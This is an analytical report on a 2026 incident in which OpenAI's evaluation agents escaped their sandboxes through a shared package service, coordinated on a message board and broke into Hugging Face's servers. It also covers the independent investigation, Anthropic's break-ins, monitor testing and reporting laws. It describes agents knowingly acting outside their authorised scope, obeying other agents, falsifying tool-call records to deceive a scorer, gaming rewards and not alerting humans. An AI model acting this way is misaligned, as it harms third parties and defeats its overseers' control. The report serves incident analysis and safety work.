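On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service, failed, and accidentally left a file in the service. On 12 May, an agent with a similar problem left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential that allowed them to write to the service, so they did not have to break in.

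By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, partly using information from the notes. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used another flaw to gain administrator rights over the service.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, after agents scanned the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Heavy activity continued for another week and brought the package service down late on 4 July.

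Responders who examined the outage the next day found that agents had taken administrator control. OpenAI took the service offline and had a rebuilt version running on 6 July. It removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

### The intrusion

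Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board by that evening. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used the main board over the next five days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same investigation, reports that within four hours the agents had figured out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them a cheat that worked for every task. But they had also read the paper that describes the test, and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the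 specified weakness. They spent much of the next few days looking for ways to deceive this scorer. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the flag alone would have been enough.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and it posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return private data, including some of the company's own credentials. By the afternoon, another agent was running commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents eventually took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

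At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but they could not identify it, and nobody has publicly explained why the agents stopped. Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by shutting out the remaining agents, after most had already stopped.

### How the two companies made the connection

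Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) quotes the company's statement that an "autonomous AI agent system" had driven the intrusion "end to end". OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity in the research network. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI treats these attacks as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's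 package server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

A week after the attack ended, OpenAI discovered through an alert about something else that its own agents were involved. The match between the two companies' records is strong evidence, because each company had collected its records before it knew what the other had.

Hugging Face also produced its own reconstruction, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates to 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying it recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It took them from logs on an outside sandbox that the agents had used and matched them with its own platform's logs.

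### How METR and Redwood reconstructed the agents' behaviour

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. They had a copy of the main message board with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and reassembling them left the investigators with over 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' full written reasoning.

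OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how many were missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they held. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates of the first set, using a simpler rule that included any ExploitGym run from the period that mentioned the main board.

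The investigators repeated the test on the larger set. For 93 of 100 sampled messages, they found the exact action that had posted the message, and for six more they found the probable author. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board. The sample supports "over 95%" better than "well over 95%", because even if missing agents had posted 4.7% of messages, a sample of 100 would include at most one of those messages about 5% of the time. Some transcripts also end early, and others lost a stretch when an agent's environment reset, so Wijk and colleagues estimate that they saw a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

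The test starts from messages on the main board, so it cannot detect an agent that joined the attack without posting there. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through outside services. The investigators' searches of the transcripts suggest that only a small part of the relevant communication happened in these other places, but those transcripts all came from searches for known signs of the incident.

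The transcripts did not give a time for each action. The investigators looked for points where an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. The median error was about 12 seconds over some 139,000 cases, but the largest was about nine hours, in a stretch with few known times. The estimates are good enough to show when hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents acted first.

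### What could have misled the investigators

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of tool calls. Agents had developed a way to make the record show one command while a different one ran, hoping to deceive the scorer. All the falsified records the investigators found were small, obvious tests. More careful falsification would be harder to notice, and the automated search missed some cases the investigators knew about. Hugging Face's own logs would be a useful check on these records.

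The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had regained administrator rights over the package service, so the agents could have edited or deleted messages. The investigators saw agents try this earlier and fail. They consider a significant alteration unlikely but cannot rule it out.

The investigators also could not question or replay the internal research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and encrypted its weights. This was a reasonable way to contain a model that had just attacked another company, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the agents would have stayed within their limits with clearer instructions or a task they could solve. OpenAI has kept the model in restricted storage, so somebody could still run those tests under tight controls.

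The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For instance, one agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with a harmless-sounding description. The model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analysis suggested that the agent might have believed it had the owner's approval. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. The model's errors probably make the agents look better than they should, which weakens findings of innocence more than findings of misconduct.

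### The four explanations

**Component bug.** The package service had several flaws that its maker did not know about. In June, for example, it granted administrator rights in response to a request it should have refused. These flaws were enabling conditions, but they do not explain why agents were looking for a way out, and an agent that kept to its task would not have exploited them. The investigators understand that the service was never designed to stop its users from communicating, so the message board did not depend on a flaw.

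**Adversarial action.** Hugging Face considered the incident an attack, and eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company informed law enforcement. But neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators identified a person who directed it. As far as the investigators could tell, nearly all the agents had started with ordinary ExploitGym instructions.

The agents took orders from one another. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments, and in a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 25 appeared to have joined at least partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. This resembles prompt injection in that the agents acted on text from a source with no authority over them, but no person had written the text or told an agent to write it, so it was not adversarial action.

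**Unexpected input.** The impossible tasks are a much better fit. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. An agent that cannot solve its task tends to keep working, so the effect of impossible tasks is hard to separate from the effect of longer reasoning without giving agents solvable tasks and the same amount of time.

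OpenAI had reason to expect this. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and Wijk and colleagues cite their estimate as 30 to 40%. That is higher than OpenAI's 22%, perhaps because models sometimes get the right flag by a route the designers did not intend. In May, agents had also responded to impossible training tasks by probing the same package service. OpenAI attributes the July incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but according to its own chronology, much of the same combination had occurred two months earlier.

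**Knowing violation.** ExploitGym's instructions clearly limited agents to the specified weakness. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. In the break-ins at Anthropic, by contrast, models often claimed to have permission or mistook real systems for simulated ones.

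A few agents changed their behaviour because of these limits. One refused to join the attack. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, because it regarded this as social engineering. These cases are better evidence than the written remarks alone that the agents could act on the limits they recognised. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

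It is unclear how many agents recognised the violation, because the investigators looked for signs of recognition in only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time. The conduct of the two agents quoted above meets the definition of a knowing violation, but 700 agents joined the attack and some may not have considered the limit.

OpenAI later found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. Some agents had already written that the attack was out of scope, so a misunderstanding about the limit would not explain the drop for them. It seems more likely that they were weakly committed to the limit and that firmer instructions strengthened that commitment. The experiment was preliminary and changed the instructions and the software together, so it does not show which mattered.

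Training probably contributed to this tendency. OpenAI found cases in training where the research model was rewarded after breaking out of its assigned environment to get an answer. In one of the training runs behind the model, this kind of probing became more common over time. Agents also began to share more serious kinds of information without permission, although the overall frequency of unauthorised communication stayed about the same.

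Impossible tasks and knowing violations by at least some of the agents therefore combined to start the incident. Neither was enough by itself. An agent can report that a task is impossible, and most of the agents OpenAI launched never appeared on the main board.

### The enabling conditions

The shared credential let agents write to the package service in May and helped them become administrators in June. Its role in July is less clear, because OpenAI had removed it by then and agents still set up a new message board. It may have had an effect through training. According to OpenAI, the research model's training overlapped with the period when agents had the first message board and internet access through the service. If the model learned then that the service was a good place to find other agents and reach the internet, removing the credential in July came too late. Nobody has tested this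 by training a model without that experience.

The package service was a more direct weakness. OpenAI relied on the sandboxes to separate the agents from the internet and from one another, but every sandbox could reach the same package service, and both kinds of isolation failed through it. Hugging Face had weaknesses too, including a public dataset on its platform that contained working user credentials, and servers that agents could manipulate with specially prepared files.

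Several people at OpenAI saw signs of the problem before the intrusion.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use the board |
| 27 June | Responders linked a network scan to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
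| 5 July | Responders found that agents had administrator control of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations two days later |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping ExploitGym the same day |

OpenAI writes that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the significance of the agents' communication. The responders of 27 June had already identified the message board, but this information did not reach the people who could have acted on it. When OpenAI rebuilt the service, it treated the problem mainly as a security flaw, which it removed. To address the agents' behaviour as well, it would have needed to investigate why they were looking for a way out and whether they would look again.

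OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning, part of a wider corrective plan, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, did not stop the run. Earlier detection would have helped only if the person who received the alert had understood it and had the authority to act.

### Where the accounts differ

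OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. In their sample of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned each agent one main motive, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

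The sequence of events favours their account. The agents could already generate the right flags on 8 July, three days before they broke into Hugging Face, so they did not need to steal any. They thought they lacked a way to make a flag look honestly earned. The two accounts are still broadly compatible, since deceiving a scorer and stealing an answer are both ways to get a reward without doing the task.

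How to prevent similar attacks depends on what the agents were looking for. If they were looking for solutions, OpenAI could reduce the risk by keeping solutions offline. But if they were trying to understand the scorer, any system that might contain information about it was a potential target, including OpenAI's own.

Hugging Face's reconstruction is a good source for what the agents did on its systems, but a weaker one for their motives, because the company did not have the written reasoning in OpenAI's transcripts. Hugging Face's account of the response emphasises its own success. SecurityBrief UK quotes the company as saying that it "detected and dissected" the intrusion largely with its own AI. It did cut off the agents a little over two days after they first extracted data from its servers, well before OpenAI knew of the intrusion. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have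 prompted a faster response. The METR and Redwood investigators take no position on whether OpenAI could have responded faster, because its response was outside their agreed scope.

The accounts also differ on small facts. OpenAI reports that an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. The times agree to within a few minutes, so both probably describe the same discovery. The agent's original message should show which figure is right.

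### Which conclusions rest on independent evidence

| Conclusion | Evidence | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Records of both companies | Each company collected its own |
| Agents coordinated on a message board | Copy of the board, transcripts | Outsiders analysed records from OpenAI |
| Some agents recognised that the attack was out of scope | Written reasoning | Outsiders analysed records from OpenAI |
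| Most agents wanted information about the scorer | Labels assigned by GPT-5.6 Sol | Outsiders directed the analysis but barely checked the labels |
| Staff saw the message board on 27 June and let the run continue | OpenAI's account | None |
| OpenAI's commercial safeguards would have flagged the attack | OpenAI's own experiments | None |

Independent records support only the first conclusion. For the next three, the investigators depended on OpenAI to supply complete and genuine material. Their sampling test is reasonable evidence that the material was nearly complete. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, which bears on the investigation's independence, but they write that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text.

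The account of May and June relies almost entirely on OpenAI's own statements. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the service was rebuilt. It dates from 26 June and confirms that agents already had a message board. OpenAI's admission about 27 June is credible because the company had a reason to leave out something so embarrassing. The admission does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. To find out, an outside investigator would need the alert, the messages staff exchanged about it and the rules they were following that day.

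## Preventing recurrence and checking the investigation

About two days after OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July 2026, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. If the same behaviour returns by another route after a repair, the finding that led to the repair was probably incomplete.

### Matching the remedy to the finding

For a component bug, engineers repair the component and add a *regression test*, a stored case they run against every later version. If the reader agent took the first account number on each page, the tests should include the invoice it misread and others where the right number comes second or last. Because a model's output varies, engineers need to run each case many times and set a tolerated error rate.

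If the company wrongly blames a bug, it may pay for a repair that changes nothing. Suppose the wrong number came from a fraudster's letter and the reader agent copied it correctly. The agent will also copy the number in the fraudster's next letter. If there is an even chance that the fraudster will try again for the same 48,000 euros, the mistake costs the company an expected 24,000 euros on top of the repair.

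An attacker can reword a message faster than a company can write filters for it, so the more lasting remedy is to separate untrusted text from authority. The reader agent could pass on only a supplier's reference number, an invoice number and an amount, and ordinary code could look up the supplier's confirmed account. No wording from an email would then reach the agent that makes payments, and no email could choose where the money goes. (The amount would still come from the email, so a forged invoice could make the company overpay a real supplier.)

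Agents need the same separation from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. OpenAI is building training tasks that teach models to distrust such instructions. Training is a weaker safeguard than a channel that cannot carry such instructions, because a model may not fully learn to distrust them.

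If the company mistakes an honest email about a merger for an attack, it may block a good supplier and spend weeks looking for a fraudster who doesn't exist. Separating text from authority would still prevent the next wrong payment, so the main harm is lost time and goodwill.

After an unexpected input, the company should check the assumption that failed and give the agent a safe way to stop. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to do both before they start. It asks them to verify the isolation of the test environment before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task is solvable in principle. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if somebody has left a connection open. The statement "You do not have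 internet access" would then be false and might lead the model to doubt that the internet is real.

Models also need a safe way to stop during training. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. Without such a reward, a model may learn that honestly reporting a failure scores no better than giving up for no reason.

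Investigators who mistake an unexpected input for a knowing violation may lead the company to replace a sound model. The list of suppliers would still be missing, so the new model would face the same problem. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that researchers who have looked closely at concerning behaviour have mostly found benign explanations, so this mistake is a real danger.

If an agent knowingly broke the rules, its training needs to change, and it needs tighter limits until the change is shown to work. Anthropic has some experimental evidence on what to change. It trained a model on 80 real training environments that models had exploited, or could exploit, to earn rewards without doing the task. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public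 models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed training tasks can produce such behaviour, but not how much they contributed to the real break-ins.

Finding those tasks is difficult. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks. It reinstated them only after they were repaired. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

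Training against a violation can also teach a model to avoid detection. When Anthropic added a classifier for escape attempts to its training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding evasion. Anthropic also tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, because that might teach the model to hide its reasons, but it found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on that reasoning. An investigator who later relies on the reasoning needs to know if this happened.

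If the company doesn't recognize that the model knowingly broke a rule, it may leave the model's tendency to do so in place. Anthropic would have left such a tendency in place if it had responded to the break-ins only by improving the isolation of its tests.

### Verifying a repair

A successful repair has to stop the original failure, withstand small changes to the circumstances and leave ordinary work unharmed. In the payment example, the company could use these checks:

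| Check | Passing result | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the original run from a saved state | The old version still fails and the new one does not | The repair may recognise only this email |
| Test variants of the email | No variant redirects a payment | The testers may have missed a kind of attack |
| Process genuine invoices | Payments arrive as quickly and accurately as before | Rare invoices may be missing from the sample |
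| Try the old credentials | Every service refuses them | An intruder may hold others |
| Search past runs | Every similar case is known | The search may cover the wrong records |

The old version has to fail in the first check, because otherwise the investigator may have restored the wrong state. If the old version fails half the time from the restored state, and the new version is no better, the chance of ten replays of the new version all succeeding is 1 in 1,024.

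Someone who didn't write the repair should write the attack variants used to test it. A filter that blocks one sentence may miss the same request in another language or in an attachment, and it will miss a false account number that comes with no instruction. If 40 independent variants all fail to redirect a payment, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%, and that figure applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

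Replaying known incidents is still worthwhile, because a safeguard can fail even that test. Anthropic ran several of its safeguards on its three main incidents and found that the cybersecurity classifiers from one of its released models would have blocked all three, while the classifiers that supervise autonomous work in Claude Code would have blocked two. New monitors designed to detect reckless behaviour by examining a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

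Catching incidents that a monitor's developers already know about is weaker evidence that the monitor works than catching incidents they have never seen. OpenAI claims, for example, that its current monitoring would have given early warning of the Hugging Face breach. But during the investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the current monitor includes those improvements, OpenAI partly tested it on the same incident it had used to improve it.

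The investigator should try each old key on every service that once accepted it, since a key that has stopped working on one service may still work on another. Replacing a key also does not remove what someone created with it. In June, agents with administrator rights created a lasting user account on OpenAI's package service, which would have kept working after the original credential was withdrawn. In July, agents obtained the key that the service used to sign credentials and used it to make their own administrator credentials. After such a theft, the company has to replace the signing key and reject everything signed with the old one.

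Even this would not have been enough in July because, by OpenAI's account, agents rebuilt their message board with requests that did not require a login. The investigator should also test whether the forbidden action is possible without a credential.

A search of past runs shows whether the incident was the first of its kind. Agents wrote the first known file to the package service on 20 April, according to the list of key events at the end of OpenAI's technical report. That was 18 days before the first event in the report's main narrative. OpenAI also looked for similar behaviour on other services. It reported in an update that models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. It had found nothing else of comparable scale.

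The search should look for the behaviour, such as an agent using a credential nobody gave it, not only for the names and addresses in the first case. The investigator should also estimate how much the search misses. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found all four of its known break-ins again, which is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. If the scan detected only half of such break-ins, it would still find four out of four about 6% of the time. The company could get a better estimate by hiding a few hundred realistic examples among the records and counting how many the search finds.

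### OpenAI's four-part plan

OpenAI published its corrective plan on 26 August in the technical report and the accompanying post. Some measures were already in force and others were still in development.

| Part | Described as in force | Described as under way |
|---|---|---|
| Security and containment | High-risk code has to run in isolated virtual machines | More isolated sandboxes, narrower outbound connections, continuous automated attacks on the company's own defences |
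| Monitoring | Monitors read the reasoning in all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Coverage of every workload in which a model has tools |
| Alignment | Wider use of existing alignment training | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions and to respect limits during long tasks |
| Incident response | Alerts page staff at any hour, and a 30-minute rule governs the most severe | Severity levels, clearer decision rights, tools to stop evaluations across the company |

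Under the 30-minute rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, such a rule would have required the on-call staff to justify letting the ExploitGym run continue. The rule applies only if the system rates the alert as severe enough, so its effectiveness depends heavily on the unfinished work on severity levels. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

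The plan addresses the main causes the investigation identified. Stronger isolation deals with the package service, and the new training deals with agents that took orders from one another or would not give up. But OpenAI describes several measures only by their purpose. An outsider can check whether every relevant run has a monitor, but would need a test and a passing score to check whether training has made a model "discerning" about other agents.

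OpenAI also temporarily slowed some of its work to strengthen its safeguards. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it did this because of the incident and because its upcoming Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. On 26 August, some research workloads were slowly resuming, others needed further upgrades, and OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was on hold.

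The plan gives no completion dates for its unfinished parts, so it is hard to tell how much of it OpenAI had completed by December. Outsiders have tested one part, the internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat this monitoring and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. The exercise shows that OpenAI was willing to have its monitoring attacked, and that the monitoring still had gaps two months after the plan appeared. A similar METR exercise at Anthropic in March had also found several vulnerabilities.

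### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

Anthropic's first repairs, described on 31 August, focused on cybersecurity tests. It paused those tests and built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation. By the end of August, its internal and external cybersecurity tests had resumed, as had most training, although some high-risk training environments still needed manual review or a newer classifier.

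Anthropic's August repairs protected the kind of test in which the first incidents had occurred. The cases it published on 9 October came mostly from other kinds of work, such as web browsing and data analysis. They showed that the repairs were too narrow, because models also worked around obstacles there. At least one case, the false police tip of July, predates the repairs, so it does not show that they failed.

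Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, it also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline, and began removing or repairing training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions on their tools. When Anthropic tested its automatic blocking tools on the reported cases, the tools stopped all of them. This test again covered only known cases, and Anthropic has continued to search for others.

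The suspension is a good interim measure, because a model cannot submit a real government form without a connection. However, it hinders safety research as well as product development. Researchers learn less about how a model behaves on real websites when they test it on simulated ones, especially if the model recognises the simulation. Anthropic will eventually have to restore access under supervision to find out whether its repairs work. It has not published a deadline for meeting the condition it set for doing so.

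### What METR wants outside investigators to examine

Both plans rest on the companies' own diagnoses. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, METR proposed that companies keep systematic records of such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, which has two groups of questions.

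The first group concerns what the agents did and how far they might have gone. Investigators would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators cannot answer that last question from the records alone, because it concerns situations that never arose.

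The second group of questions concerns the behaviour's origins: whether particular training runs reinforced it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably remove its cause. The last question makes the fix part of the investigation, so outsiders would examine a plan like OpenAI's before another incident shows whether it works.

To answer these questions, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or reconstruct the environments, and interview staff. It also wants them to be able to search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to count how often similar behaviour occurred in training. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests *ablation* tests, in which researchers leave out part of the training data, retrain the model and compare its behaviour. METR accepts that a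 full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

The proposal draws on METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, agents escaped from sandboxes or gained privileges they were not supposed to have. In others, they made up results or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for the report.

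The 44 incidents are good evidence that the problem affects more than one company. They do not give a rate, which would require the number of runs in which agents could have misbehaved and a consistent way of finding the cases. A company that searches its records carefully will report more incidents than one that doesn't, so ranking companies by the number they report would make the careful ones look worse.

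### Access and redaction

METR's investigation at OpenAI fell well short of what METR had proposed. The investigators had no access to the main model and had to keep to seven questions about events between 7 and 13 July. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI did let them return twice when the first set of records proved inadequate.

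The terms Anthropic announced on 9 September for the investigation of its four break-ins are broader. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended in early November. METR's list of publications in late November did not yet include a report on the break-ins.

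Access determines what investigators can learn, and the publication terms determine how much of it others can check. These terms have varied from one METR project to the next:

| METR's work | The company's power over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control | METR published its own conclusions |
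| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, August | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The authors noted any removal important to their conclusions |
| Review of part of Anthropic's risk report, October | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it | No redactions |
| Assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

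The last two projects show how the terms work in practice, though neither investigated an incident. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report. After the company commented, they made minor changes to wording and method but kept all their conclusions. A veto can therefore have no visible effect on the published text, although reviewers may be more cautious from the start if a company can suppress their work.

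For the November assessment, Anthropic gave METR far more information and then withheld much of it from the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details would show others how to go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR.

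### Is company-controlled access independent?

Critics of the Hugging Face investigation objected that OpenAI chose the questions, supplied the records, and could remove material before publication. The investigators also depended on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents. OpenAI paid for the computing they used in their analysis, which they estimated was worth about 400,000 dollars. On this view, the investigators may have been honest and skilful, but the arrangement let OpenAI claim credit for an independent investigation without submitting to one. Some critics want AI companies to give outsiders the kind of access and editorial freedom that aviation accident investigators have, by law if necessary.

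METR has mostly responded by disclosing its terms. It keeps the right to tell readers whether a company has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend heavily on the redacted material. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and computing. METR's July proposal also shows that it wants much more access than OpenAI gave it.

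Disclosure prevents readers from mistaking a redacted report for a complete one, but they still cannot know whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from the missing evidence. It also does little about the choice of questions, since even an unredacted report can miss a cause outside its scope.

The problem is most serious for knowing violations, where the cause may lie in training. A developer has good commercial reasons to hide the details of its training, but outsiders may need those details to judge the repair. A second group of investigators could see the unredacted evidence and publish only whether it supports the findings. This would protect the developer's secrets, but the developer would have to agree to it unless a public authority had the power to demand the records.

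### Legal duties to report

The law already requires some developers to report incidents, but the rules differ in what they cover and how much information about causes they require.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Must the report explain the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | At most 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the gravest disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider has to investigate and take corrective action |
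| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | The Act asks for relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers in the previous row that have signed the Code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, with a root cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
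| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models, to the state | 72 hours | No |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents such as deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. It will have little practical effect until the Act's postponed high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. It helps investigators by requiring providers to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that hurriedly retrained or deleted a model after an incident could break this rule and destroy evidence.

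Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out detailed requirements. Signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, have five days to submit an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. They then update the authorities at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The root cause analysis must cover the model's outputs, the factors that contributed to them, and any failure of the safeguards.

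OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. The duty to report may not have applied, because the EU's obligations cover models that a company places on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the agents. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, was also involved, which strengthens the case that the duty applied.

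SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a critical safety incident narrowly, and most of the categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents in the July incident tried to deceive a scorer during a test of hacking ability, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it qualifies. A report needs to include only the date, a plain description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model.

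New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but both laws require a description of the incident, not an analysis of its cause.

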